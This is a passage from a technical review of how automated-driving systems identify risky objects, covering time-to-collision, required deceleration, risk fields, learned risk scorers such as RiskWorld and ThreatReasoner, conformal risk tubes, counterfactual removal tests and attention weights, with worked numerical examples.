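The best-known measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car directly ahead, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (v_ego − v_ahead)

In the street scene from section 1, the car ahead is 30 m away and 4 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, so the TTC is 7.5 s. If both cars were travelling at the same speed, the TTC would be infinite, even with a gap of only 2 m. Time headway covers that case. It is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the car ahead is now:

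headway = gap / v_ego

Here the headway is 30/14, or 2.1 s. According to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, regulators in several countries use headway to advise drivers and to set thresholds for fines.

Required deceleration measures how hard the ego vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. For a car ahead that keeps its speed, the formula is:

required deceleration = (v_ego − v_ahead)² / (2 × gap)

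If the ego vehicle takes 0.5 s to react, the gap shrinks to 28 m and the required deceleration is 16/56, or 0.3 m/s². Easing off the accelerator would probably be enough.

The pedestrian is much more urgent. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian enters the ego vehicle's path after 1.4 s and leaves it after 2.9 s. The ego vehicle arrives after 2.0 s, so the two would collide. To stop in the 21 m left after its reaction time, the ego vehicle must brake at 14²/(2 × 21), or 4.7 m/s². That is hard braking, but less than the 7 m/s² that Mori and colleagues assumed for a self-driving car (section 2). With a reaction time of 1 s, the ego vehicle would need the full 7 m/s².

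| | Car ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30 m | 28 m |
| TTC | 7.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Time headway | 2.1 s | Not applicable |
| Required deceleration after 0.5 s | 0.3 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |

Distance alone ranks these two objects poorly. The pedestrian is only 2 m closer than the car, but the ego vehicle has to brake about 16 times as hard for the pedestrian. If the car were 26 m away, it would rank first by distance, even though the deceleration required for it would still be only 0.3 m/s². A rule that flags everything within 10 m would flag neither object. By the time the ego vehicle was 10 m from the pedestrian, stopping would require 33 m/s², several times what a car can manage.

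*AuthSim* (2025) points out that braking alone can't prevent a collision if the required deceleration exceeds what the vehicle can achieve. That limit varies with the tyres and the road. On a wet road where the ego vehicle could brake at only 4 m/s², it could not stop before reaching the pedestrian. The Crash Potential Index, which *PRISMA* (2023) describes, is the probability that the required deceleration will exceed the available deceleration in a given period.

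### What the formulas leave out

These measures take little computation, need no training data and have a clear physical meaning, as *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes. But they depend on simple assumptions about what other road users will do. Required deceleration, for example, assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its present motion, according to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023). If the car ahead braked at 7 m/s², it would stop within about 7 m, and the ego vehicle would have to decelerate at 3.3 m/s² to stop behind it, up from 0.3 m/s². The TTC for the car ahead would still be 7.5 s when it began to brake.

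TTC also works less well at junctions. The formula for a car ahead would give an oncoming car 56 m away, travelling at 14 m/s, a TTC of 2.0 s, the same as the pedestrian's, even if the car is keeping to its own lane. The general definition in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* avoids this by making TTC infinite if the two predicted paths don't meet. But TTC is then also infinite for a near miss. For example, if the pedestrian walked at 0.8 m/s, the ego vehicle would pass with less than half a metre to spare. A related measure, time to closest encounter, is paired with the smallest predicted distance, which would show the near miss.

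Engineers also have to decide which values count as dangerous. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is no agreed threshold for time-to-collision (TTC) except at very low values, and many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 s end safely. Such measures can rank encounters by severity, but they are unreliable for estimating how likely a crash is.

### Probability times severity

TTC measures urgency, but it doesn't include how bad a collision would be. A common definition of risk includes severity:

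risk = probability of collision × severity

At constant speeds, the ego vehicle would hit the car ahead at a relative speed of 4 m/s and the pedestrian at 14 m/s. If severity grows with the square of speed, as kinetic energy does, hitting the pedestrian is about 12 times as severe. The two objects would carry equal risk only if a collision with the car were about 12 times as likely. The difference in severity is even greater in practice because a pedestrian has no bodywork for protection. The Crash Index, described in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, similarly combines a version of TTC with a severity estimate based on speed.

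The probability of a collision is harder to calculate. If a system predicts only one future, a collision is either certain or impossible, so the system has to predict several and assign a probability to each. For example, it might assign a 60% probability to the pedestrian walking on and 40% to the pedestrian stopping at the kerb.

The calculated risk also depends on what the ego vehicle is assumed to do. If the calculation assumes that the ego vehicle will brake for a pedestrian, the probability of a collision is close to zero. A system that discarded low-risk objects would discard the pedestrian and no longer brake for them. For object selection, the calculation should therefore assume that the ego vehicle doesn't respond to the object.

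### Risk fields

A risk field gives a level of danger to every point on the road. In driving safety field theory, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* explains, each obstacle and road boundary produces a repulsive field that weakens with distance and depends on relative motion. The driver follows the path with the lowest total exposure. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) describes one such model that overlays a potential field, a kinetic field and a behaviour field, which broadly represent stationary objects, moving objects and the driver. In simplified form, the risk at a point x is:

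risk(x) = Σ strength_i × decay(distance from x to object i)

Suppose the parked van's risk field has a strength of 8 and halves with every metre. The risk is 4 at 1 m and 2 at 2 m, so the planner can lower it by leaving more room. Time to collision (TTC) doesn't reflect this difference, because it is infinite whether the car passes the van at 2 m or at 20 cm. A system could select objects by ranking how much each adds to the risk along the planned path.

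Adding up the fields could let twenty traffic cones outweigh one pedestrian. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that simple addition may be too crude, that the right settings differ between drivers, and that risk fields are reactive and don't predict other road users' strategies.

### RiskWorld predicts the next three seconds

A network can learn more complicated patterns of movement than a formula that assumes constant speed can describe. *RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how each object's relation to the ego vehicle will change, and then to score the object's risk from that prediction.

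RiskWorld takes as input 0.8 s of front-camera video, the tracks of up to 64 objects and the ego vehicle's motion. A pretrained video network describes the scene and each object, and an attention layer updates each description using the others. The system then predicts how each object's description will change over the next 3 s, in 60 steps, without generating images. At each step, it predicts the object's position relative to the ego vehicle, its distance and its risk. It computes the object's final score from the average of the 60 predicted states and flags the object if the score is at least 0.70.

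During training, the network learns from what happened next in each recording. For the object that caused the danger, the target risk rises as the event approaches:

target = exp(−time until the event / T)

If T were 1 s, the target would be 0.14 two seconds before the event, 0.37 one second before and 1 when it began. The target is 0 for all other objects. When in use, the system has only past and present data.

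Li and colleagues tested RiskWorld on RiskBench, a set of 6,916 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The table compares it with fixed-distance rules, a method that predicts trajectories and checks them for collisions (QCNet), and an accident-prediction network they adapted to score objects (FLaRA). The false alarms in the table come from scenes with no dangerous interaction.

| Method | Overall F1 | False alarms | Recall in collision scenes |
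|---|---|---|---|
| RiskWorld | 63.0% | 2.1% | 40.4% |
| FLaRA (adapted) | 61.8% | 4.1% | 41.5% |
| Everything within 10 m | 53.6% | 15.2% | 62.4% |
| QCNet | 46.4% | 14.5% | 45.4% |
| Everything within 5 m | 30.0% | 3.3% | 27.7% |

RiskWorld has the best overall score and raises few false alarms, but in collision scenes it found the dangerous object less often than the 10 m rule did. Some of these misses may be late detections, because the test scores every frame. Late detection still matters, because a car travelling at 14 m/s needs 21 m to stop, even if it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s². RiskWorld found 77% of risky objects closer than 5 m and 67% of those between 5 and 10 m, but only 25% of those between 10 and 20 m.

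RiskWorld's ranking is more reliable than its cutoff. At the critical moment, the dangerous object had the highest score in at least 94% of scenarios of each type. Yet the dangerous object's average score was 0.65 in interactive scenes and 0.63 in obstacle scenes, below the cutoff of 0.70. This favours using the scores to prioritise objects rather than to filter them out, because filtering at 0.70 would remove some objects that RiskWorld had correctly ranked first.

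Step-by-step prediction of the future contributed less to performance than the system's design might suggest. Removing it lowered overall F1 by 2.8 points but raised F1 in collision scenes from 56.0% to 59.9%. Removing the pretrained video features lowered F1 by 12.4 points.

In another test, a planner received only the objects that each method had selected. In obstacle scenes, the planner crashed 24% of the time with RiskWorld's selections, 26% with the 10 m rule's, and 5% when it received only the true risk object. In interactive scenes, the rates were 1.1%, 6.2% and 0.4% respectively. RiskWorld has not yet been tested in real traffic, and Li and colleagues list rare behaviour and heavily hidden objects as open problems.

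### Conformal risk tubes

A risk score doesn't directly indicate how reliable it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (Fu and Chen, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty. Its system produces a "risk tube", which lists the objects that may be dangerous and when the danger from each is likely to start and end over the next eight time steps (about 2 s).

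The uncertainty comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a margin for new predictions. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled examples that the model didn't see in training, and they want to be right at least 90% of the time. They calculate the model's error on each example, sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, q. If the next example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than q is therefore at least 90%. In general:

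P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate that the engineers are willing to accept, 10% in this example.

The error of a risk score between 0 and 1 is its distance from the true label, which is 1 for risky and 0 for not risky. If q is 0.3, the system treats scores of 0.7 or more as risky and scores of 0.3 or less as safe. Scores in between are ambiguous, and this buffer stops an object from switching rapidly back and forth between the two labels. Fu and Chen calculate a separate q for each time step and for each of four kinds of danger: interactions, collisions, obstacles and hidden hazards.

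The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new city, heavy snow or a different camera could break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over many cases, so a system could meet a 90% target by being right about 95% of vehicles but only 60% of children, if vehicles were common enough. The labels come from human judgements of when a danger begins and ends, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover collisions. It also doesn't cover objects that the detector never found.

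A tube is less likely to be right at every time step than at any single one. If each of eight steps were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all eight would be right only 43% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher. Fu and Chen don't state which α they used, but they measured how often a tube covered the whole period of danger.

On about 1,000 scenarios they built in CARLA, the tubes covered the whole period for 85% of risky objects in scenes with one danger and 83% in scenes with several. The same network with a fixed cutoff covered 67% and 63%. The better coverage required tubes that were 75% larger in scenes with one danger and 140% larger in scenes with several. When the system used detected boxes instead of perfect ones, coverage fell by 7 and 10 percentage points.

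Fu and Chen then used the tubes to decide when to issue braking alerts. In scenes with one danger, alerting for every object within 10 m gave an average of 43.3 alerts. Alerting only for those that were also in a risk tube cut this to 23.7, and the correct number was 16.2. Mistimed alerts fell from 29.5 to 16.3, but that count includes both unnecessary and missing alerts, so it doesn't show whether the system missed more dangers.

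### ThreatReasoner and drivers' threat labels

A system can also learn to rate risk from drivers' judgments. In *Attention to Threat-Relevant Objects*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five experienced drivers mark threatening objects in 936 images of unusual road scenes and rate each threat high, medium or low. The drivers discussed large disagreements but kept small ones, because cautious and bold drivers may reasonably rate the same traffic cone differently.

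The labels served only as a test. To train a vision-language model called ThreatReasoner, He, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled images and reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for each image, and a program gives each answer a reward, r. The training method then compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

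If four answers scored 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages would be 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes answers like the first more likely and those like the last less likely.

The program rewards an answer for using the right format, for not repeating itself and for listing a suitable number of objects. The reward for the number of objects rises to its maximum at five and falls to zero at ten. Without this reward, the easiest way for the model to avoid repetition is to list only one object, and the model found fewer threats than it did before training.

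None of these rewards depends on whether an object is dangerous. They train the model to consider about five objects separately, so any knowledge of danger must come from what it had learned before. Five may also be the wrong target for a street with one hazard or a school crossing with ten children.

In the test, each model could draw at most as many boxes as there were labelled threats. ThreatReasoner found 64% of the threats on average, compared with 54% for VisionReasoner, the model it was built on. ThreatReasoner found 82% of the high threats. Its threat ratings were off by an average of 0.78 levels, compared with 0.95 for VisionReasoner. The drivers' ratings differed from one another by an average of 0.37 levels. ThreatReasoner underrated high threats, the top level, by an average of 1.18 levels.

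He, Chen and colleagues also built a version that needed no training. They gave a general-purpose model the boxes from a detector and the distances from a depth estimator, then prompted it to assess each object's risk. This version did slightly better, finding 67% of the threats with an average error of 0.69 levels, so better measurements may help as much as better reasoning. Both methods use a single image, which can't directly show speed. In the street scene, they would have to infer from posture that the pedestrian is walking towards the road.

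### Perceived and calculated risk

Drivers' ratings measure perceived risk, which can differ from calculated risk in predictable ways. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, drivers overestimate the risk from vehicles approaching on a collision course and underestimate the risk from vehicles in adjacent lanes. They also tend to give too much weight to small chances of a catastrophe. *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) adds that perceived risk varies with gender, age and driving experience. A network trained on drivers' ratings may learn their biases, and could underestimate the risk from a car about to move over from an adjacent lane.

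In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched short clips of motorway driving, and used them to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event. A neural network predicted these curves from the vehicles' motion with an average error of 0.51 points on a ten-point scale. Two physics-based models, one of them a risk field, had errors of 1.62 and 2.12 points, even though the researchers had fitted them to the same training events. Perceived risk therefore depends on motion in a way that these simple models don't capture well. The network relied more on closing speed and required braking while risk was rising, and more on spacing and speed while it was falling.

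Perceived risk can also be wrong because the driver has stopped looking. Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, assume that a driver who looks away expects the car ahead to continue at its last observed speed. They add this to the usual formula for the distance at which a collision warning should sound:

D = v_ego × t + v_ego² / (2a_ego) − v_ahead² / (2a_ahead) + 1.8 × (v_seen − v_ahead)

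Here t is the driver's reaction time, a_ego and a_ahead are the two cars' maximum decelerations, and v_seen is the speed of the car ahead when the driver last looked. In the street scene, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and both cars able to brake at 7 m/s², the first three terms add up to 28 m. The gap is 30 m, so these terms alone do not trigger the warning. If the driver last saw the car ahead travelling at 14 m/s, the final term adds 7 m, which brings the total to 35 m and triggers the warning.

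Biswas and colleagues tested the new formula on recordings of real warnings. It warned correctly in 11 cases (73% of those where a warning was necessary), compared with 6 (40%) for the conventional formula. It also gave more false alarms, warning in 29% of unnecessary cases compared with 16% for the conventional formula, although the researchers describe it as reducing them.

Like an inattentive driver, a self-driving system that stops updating its data on an object because it looked unimportant has to predict the object's movement from old data. A system should decide when to brake using risk calculated from current measurements. Perceived risk is more useful for passenger comfort, since passengers may feel unsafe when their car follows another closely, even if the computer can react in time.

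### Does "high" mean the same thing everywhere?

The word "high" can mean different things. In Rank2Tell (section 4), annotators could give high importance to a green light, which poses no danger by itself. In the ThreatReasoner test, "high" reflects how threatening five drivers considered an object. RiskWorld's score estimates whether an object is the one labeled in the benchmark as the source of danger.

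A score of 0.70 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% probability that an object is risky. Risky objects are rare, so Li and colleagues gave them extra weight in training, which pushes scores up. If 5% of objects were risky and training gave the risky and safe groups equal total weight, a score of 0.70 would correspond to a real probability of about 11%. Risk tubes partly solve this problem by calibrating the scores, but the cutoffs differ by type of danger, so a score of 0.65 could count as risky for an obstacle and ambiguous for a hidden hazard.

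Even people's risk ratings mean different things in different scenes. He, Li and colleagues compared clips that people had rated at about 4. The average risk over the whole clip was 3.3 when another vehicle was merging with sideways movement, but 2.0 when a merging vehicle braked hard. Two other clips had nearly the same peak risk, but the average risk was almost twice as high in the clip where a car followed closely throughout as in the one with a brief scare.

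These differences matter less if a system only ranks the objects within one scene. But ranking can't determine how many objects to keep. A system that always keeps the top three could keep three harmless objects on a quiet street and discard two of five children in the road at a school crossing. A fixed score cutoff avoids this only if a given score means the same level of risk in both places.

Defining risk levels physically can make them comparable. "High" could mean that the ego vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to avoid a collision. The pedestrian would then be high risk and the car ahead low risk, whichever model rated them. This definition would still miss a child hidden behind the van, and it would depend on accurate measurements of speed and distance. Engineers could test a learned level similarly, by measuring what share of the objects rated "high" later required hard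 braking and checking whether that share stayed the same in different towns, weather and traffic.

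## Can a system find relevant objects by imagining them gone or moving differently?

Most of the methods so far learn from people which objects matter. A counterfactual test instead measures how each object affects the system's driving plan. The system plans once with every detected object, then changes or removes one of them and plans again. The difference between the two plans is that object's importance score. The system repeats the test for each object.

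Suppose the ego vehicle in the street scene from section 1 plans to brake for the pedestrian at 4.7 m/s² after half a second. It would travel 13.4 m in 1 s, 22.7 m in 2 s and 27.3 m in 3 s. Without the pedestrian, it would keep its speed and travel 14, 28 and 42 m. The two plans differ by 6.9 m on average, so the pedestrian scores 6.9. The parked van scores zero because removing it changes nothing. The car ahead also scores zero, but only because the ego vehicle would stop for the pedestrian anyway.

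### Finding what made a driver stop

An early form of the test uses a model of a human driver instead of a planner. *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) trained a network on videos from the Honda Research Institute to predict whether the driver would go or stop, counting a swerve as a stop. The training labels recorded what the driver did, but not which object caused it.

When the network predicts a stop, the system masks one tracked vehicle or pedestrian throughout the roughly 6.7 s clip and predicts again. It repeats this for each tracked vehicle and pedestrian and selects the one whose removal makes "go" most likely.

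The table compares DROID with a random choice and with a network that predicts gaze (section 3). Each score is an average over stricter and looser requirements for how closely the selected box must match the annotators' box.

| What made the driver react | Random choice | Predicted gaze | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 5.5% | 21.3% | 57.5% |
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1% | 16.8% | 32.5% |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4% | 10.0% | 28.4% |
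| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1% | 8.9% | 12.9% |

DROID did much better than predicted gaze on vehicles but only slightly better on pedestrians. Even under the loosest requirement, it found the right pedestrian 15.5% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the network learned to favour vehicles, because the detector found about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian. Some labels may also be wrong, since annotators marked the closest object of the right type, which isn't always the one the driver reacted to.

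DROID searches for a cause only after predicting a stop. If a driver is watching a pedestrian but hasn't yet reacted, the pedestrian gets no score.

### Removing objects from a map

DROID has to process the video again for every object it removes. Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, remove objects from a map instead. Their system converts the camera images into a view from above and builds a potential field, which resembles the risk fields in section 6. Vehicles, pedestrians and road lines repel the ego vehicle, and a predicted target point attracts it:

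repulsion at a point = the largest value of K / distance²

attraction at a point = 0.75 × distance to the target

K is 1,000 for vehicles and pedestrians, 400 for road lines and 0 for everything else. To remove an object, the system deletes its repulsion. A network then predicts from the new field whether the ego vehicle would still have to react. The formula takes the largest repulsion at each point instead of the sum, so a row of parked cars can't outweigh a nearer pedestrian just by being numerous.

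On the simulated RiskBench scenarios, the method had an F1 score of 61.3%, compared with 41.0% for an earlier version of DROID. Processing time fell from about 0.43 s to 0.05 s, and false alarms about vehicles in the opposite lane fell from 1,951 to 694. Most of the improvement came from the map and the target point, since a version that used both without the potential field scored 58.7%.

On real recordings from nuScenes, the method found 73% of the risky objects, up from 51%, but its precision fell from 51% to 46%. In simulation, it was also weaker on pedestrians than on trucks, partly because small objects can be missing from the map, and the system can't test the effect of removing a pedestrian who isn't on it.

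### RAID and pedestrians who look at the car

*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) applies DROID's approach to more varied situations. Its dataset, RAID, has 4,691 clips from the San Francisco Bay Area, each showing one object that made the driver stop or deviate. The network learns from whether the driver continued or altered course, then masks objects one by one. On DROID's test data, it averaged 40.4%, versus 32.8% for DROID.

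The best version on RAID, which also learned to predict whether the driver would turn or go straight, averaged 22.1%, compared with 18.3% for the best earlier method tested. It scored 55% in congestion and 39% when a vehicle cut in, but 14% for crossing pedestrians, 5% for stop signs and 1% for traffic lights. Random choice scored 6% for stop signs and 3% for traffic lights.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the poor results for lights and signs on unreliable detection and the difficulty of reasoning about objects outside the car's path. The test itself may also contribute, because a junction often has several lights showing the same signal, so masking one still leaves the driver a reason to stop.

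RAID also includes 695 scenarios with labels for whether pedestrians were looking at the car. A pedestrian who has seen the car may be less likely to step in front of it, so Agarwal and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence:

joint risk = (object score + 1 − looking score) / 2

Suppose a pedestrian stepping into the road has an object score of 0.8 and a looking score of 0.9. The joint risk is 0.45. If the same pedestrian were looking away, with a looking score of 0.1, the joint risk would be 0.85. But someone walking away from the road, with both scores at 0.1, would get 0.5 and rank above the pedestrian who is stepping out while looking at the car.

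Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms may not deserve equal weight and that looking at a car doesn't prove awareness of it. They illustrate the formula with examples but haven't measured whether it improves risk estimates. Their face detector is also less reliable for pedestrians looking away, to whom the formula assigns higher risk. Its average precision is 36% for them, compared with 70% for pedestrians looking at the car.

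### HOIST includes objects that could become dangerous

Removing an object shows whether it affects the plan now, but not whether it could soon become dangerous (the difference between active and dormant objects in section 2). *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tested what would happen if other vehicles moved differently.

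The HOIST dataset contains 409 videos of simulated driving, each 13 seconds long and seen from above. At least five people annotated each video, from a pool of 188 hired annotators with US driving licences. They imagined taking control of the car when the video ended and marked every vehicle and pedestrian they would watch out for. In total, they marked 597 vehicles and 45 pedestrians as important.

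An object counts as important in the test if at least three annotators marked it, and as unimportant if no more than one did. The test excludes objects that exactly two annotators marked. This limits the effect of careless answers but makes the test easier by leaving out some borderline cases.

The first part of the method is a removal score. Gupta and colleagues used a driving model called LAV, which plans from laser measurements, and deleted the laser points that fell on one vehicle. The score adds up how far each of the 20 points in the planned trajectory moves:

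removal score = Σ ‖original point − new point‖²

The second part changes the other vehicle's predicted movement in three ways:

- In the hard-stop test, the vehicle stops where it is.
- In the speed-up test, it covers more distance between one predicted point and the next.
- In the lane-change test, it moves at 45 degrees into the lane to its left or right, then drives straight on.

The method also applies the same changes to the ego vehicle, in case it has to make an emergency manoeuvre. These tests check whether the two trajectories come within a safety distance of each other, without running the planner again. An earlier collision gives a higher score. The score is −k if the trajectories are closest at point k and within the safety distance there, and −20 if they never come that close.

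Gupta and colleagues rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset and take the larger:

importance = max(removal score, movement score)

In the street scene, the oncoming car has a removal score of zero, but the lane-change test could put it in the ego vehicle's path. If they collided at the fourth point, the movement score would be −4, or 0.8 after rescaling from a range of −20 to 0, and the car's importance would also be 0.8. The speed-up test probably barely changes the parked van's predicted path, because it stretches the spacing between predicted points and the van's are all in the same place. The method could therefore overlook a van that is about to pull out.

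### How well HOIST's method matched people's labels

The table gives the average precision (AP) of the full method, its parts and three simpler rankings.

| Ranking method | AP |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.710 |
| Distance from the ego vehicle | 0.630 |
| Movement tests only | 0.621 |
| Attention weights from the planner PlanT (section 8) | 0.572 |
| Removal only | 0.466 |
| Treating everything as important | 0.159 |

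Removal alone did worse than ranking objects by distance, partly because the annotators marked objects that could become dangerous, while removal finds only those that already affect the plan. The movement tests alone did about as well as ranking by distance, and only combining them with removal did clearly better.

The lane change contributed the most of the three movement tests. Without it, the full method's AP fell to 0.565, compared with 0.652 without the hard stop and 0.701 without the speed-up. Timing mattered even more, as AP fell to 0.435 when every predicted collision counted equally, no matter how far in the future it was.

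The full method ranks pedestrians by distance instead of using counterfactuals. This ranking reached an AP of 0.996, compared with 0.963 for the vehicle method, but it is weak evidence that distance is enough. The reported accuracies for pedestrians are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that only about 40 pedestrians counted in the test, and treating all of them as important gave an AP of 0.600. A set this small may contain few cases in which a nearby pedestrian is walking away and a more distant one is about to cross.

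### The planner's blind spots

If the planner ignores a pedestrian, that pedestrian gets a removal score of zero, just as a pedestrian the driver overlooked doesn't count as "active" (section 2). Removal can also score an object too high. In one HOIST scene, removing a truck made LAV plan to slow down for no good reason, so the truck got a high score. HOIST's movement tests are less prone to these errors because they check for collisions directly, but they still depend on predicted trajectories.

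In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 (section 5) on 210 nuScenes scenes. They used an image generator to paint out one object at a time and ranked the objects by how far the average planned trajectory moved. Many of the rankings were odd. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

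The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo's trajectories vary slightly with a random starting number called a seed. Across three seeds, only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. However, the model received only a single still image from the front camera, so its rankings may be more stable with normal input. An engineer can reduce the problem by running the model several times with the same objects and ignoring any score no larger than the variation between those runs.

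Retraining can change the rankings too. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict where a road user will go, and measured which surrounding road users made the predictions more accurate. A single trained network gave consistent answers, but five networks with the same design and training data and different training seeds agreed little more than they would by chance. An importance score may therefore reflect the particular trained network more than the street scene.

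### When one object can replace another

Suppose two cars have collided 40 m ahead and stopped side by side, each covering half of the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle can't leave the lane, so it plans to stop after 38 m. Removing either car doesn't change this plan because the other still blocks the way, so both have a removal score of zero, as with the two approaching cars in section 2. A system that used these scores as a hard filter would discard both cars and plan to drive through them.

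The two cars are substitute causes, because either is enough to stop the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a driver waiting behind another car at a red light would still wait if that car vanished. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a measure of how much one moving agent restricts another's options. When two agents closed in on a third, each got a score of zero, although together they left it no safe move. George and colleagues suggest considering the responsibility of groups as well as individuals.

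Lusvarghi and colleagues add each object to an empty road. This method would count both crashed cars as relevant but miss objects that matter only in combination (section 2). Lusvarghi and Gozalvez give the example of two slow cars that block both lanes. If either car were alone, the ego vehicle could pass it in the other lane without slowing down.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, can handle both cases. They average an object's effect over every order in which the objects could be added:

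score of X = average of [effect with X added − effect before X was added]

For the crashed cars, the effect is the distance the ego vehicle loses over 5 s. At 14 m/s it would cover 70 m on a clear road but only about 38 m if it has to stop, a loss of 32 m. Whichever car is counted first accounts for the whole loss and the second adds nothing, so each car averages 16 m over the two orders. For the slow cars, the effect is the ego vehicle's drop in speed from 14 to 10 m/s.

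| Score for each car | Remove one | Add one to an empty road | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crashed cars, either of which blocks the lane | 0 m | 32 m | 16 m |
| Two slow cars that together block both lanes | 4 m/s | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |

Exact Shapley values require a plan for every combination of objects, or 1,024 plans for ten objects and more than a billion for thirty. Randomly sampling the orders in which objects are added gives an approximation with far fewer plans. For a hard filter, a precaution that needs less computation is to discard one object at a time and retest the rest after each removal. After the system discarded one crashed car, the other would score 32 m, so the system would keep it. None of these methods helps if the planner ignores both cars.

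### One more run for every object

Even the simplest version needs an extra run for each object. DROID takes about 0.15 s per object, so testing ten objects one after another takes about 1.5 s, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 21 m. According to Lusvarghi and colleagues, computing one new trajectory takes about 0.13 s with HOIST's method and 0.16 s with the Autoware driving system. For the 30 objects a car might detect in dense traffic, that adds up to about 4 to 5 s.

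The runs are independent, so a system with enough processors could do them at the same time. But the test starts with a plan that includes every object, so the system couldn't use the results to avoid making that plan. The method therefore makes more sense for checking a planner or producing training labels than for reducing computation while driving.

Lusvarghi and colleagues ran the slow tests in advance on 10,000 simulated scenes and used the results as labels to train a small model, which predicts each object's score from its position, speed and expected path. The model takes 0.9 ms per object, or 27 ms for thirty. Its typical error is 0.5 m on scores that range up to 10.4 m, so it is least reliable for objects with a small effect. Each training scene had only one object, and the model does not yet account for how objects affect one another's relevance.

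## Do attention weights and written explanations show which objects the car acts on?

The counterfactual tests in section 7 need an extra run of the planner for every object, but attention weights need no extra runs because the network calculates them while it plans. A language-model driver also writes an explanation that mentions the objects it is supposedly responding to. Engineers have used attention weights and written explanations to find out which objects a car acts on, and researchers have now checked both by changing the input and measuring whether the driving changes.

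### What an attention weight measures

Many planners use a transformer, which represents each object as a token (a set of numbers) and repeatedly updates each token with information from the others. For each update, the network scores how well the other tokens match the one it is updating, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of object j = exp(match of j) / Σ exp(match of every object)

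update = Σ weight of object j × content of object j

An object's effect on the update depends on its content as well as its attention weight, so a weight of 0.6 for the car ahead doesn't mean that the car accounts for 60% of the decision. Suppose the car has a weight of 0.6, the pedestrian 0.3 and the parked van 0.1, and each object's content is just the braking it requires, which is 0.3, 4.7 and 0 m/s² respectively. Multiplying weight by content, the car contributes 0.18 m/s² and the pedestrian 1.41 m/s², so the pedestrian has almost eight times the car's effect with half its weight. A real network repeats this step in many layers, and later layers may not use everything that earlier ones passed on.

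Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) proposed using attention weights to measure how relevant each vehicle is to PlanT, a planner that takes a list of objects as input. They added up each vehicle's weights across the network and treated the vehicle with the highest total as the most relevant. A rule-based driver that reacted only to that vehicle still drove well in simulation (section 9). This shows that the ranking was useful to a different driver, but it doesn't show that PlanT itself acted on the top-ranked vehicle. Renz and colleagues also noticed that PlanT sometimes gave the most attention to a vehicle close behind and missed the one that mattered.

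Researchers who study language models had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so the earlier result didn't prove attention useless.

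### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested the idea on a newer planner, from *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). It receives a box for each object, a map of the road, the speed limit and the route. It plans eight positions a quarter of a second apart, which set the speed, and 20 points a metre apart, which set the steering. Because the objects come as a list, an experimenter can delete one without editing an image.

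In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed each object in turn and measured how the plan changed:

relevance = the larger of (change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s) and (average change in path / 1.5 m)

An object counted as relevant if the result was above 1. They then compared these objects with the ones that attention picked out, combining the weights in three ways:

- "Last" uses only the final layer and averages its weights.
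- "Sum" adds the weights from every layer, as Renz and colleagues did.
- "Rollout" multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information from input to output, with an allowance for information that bypasses the attention step.

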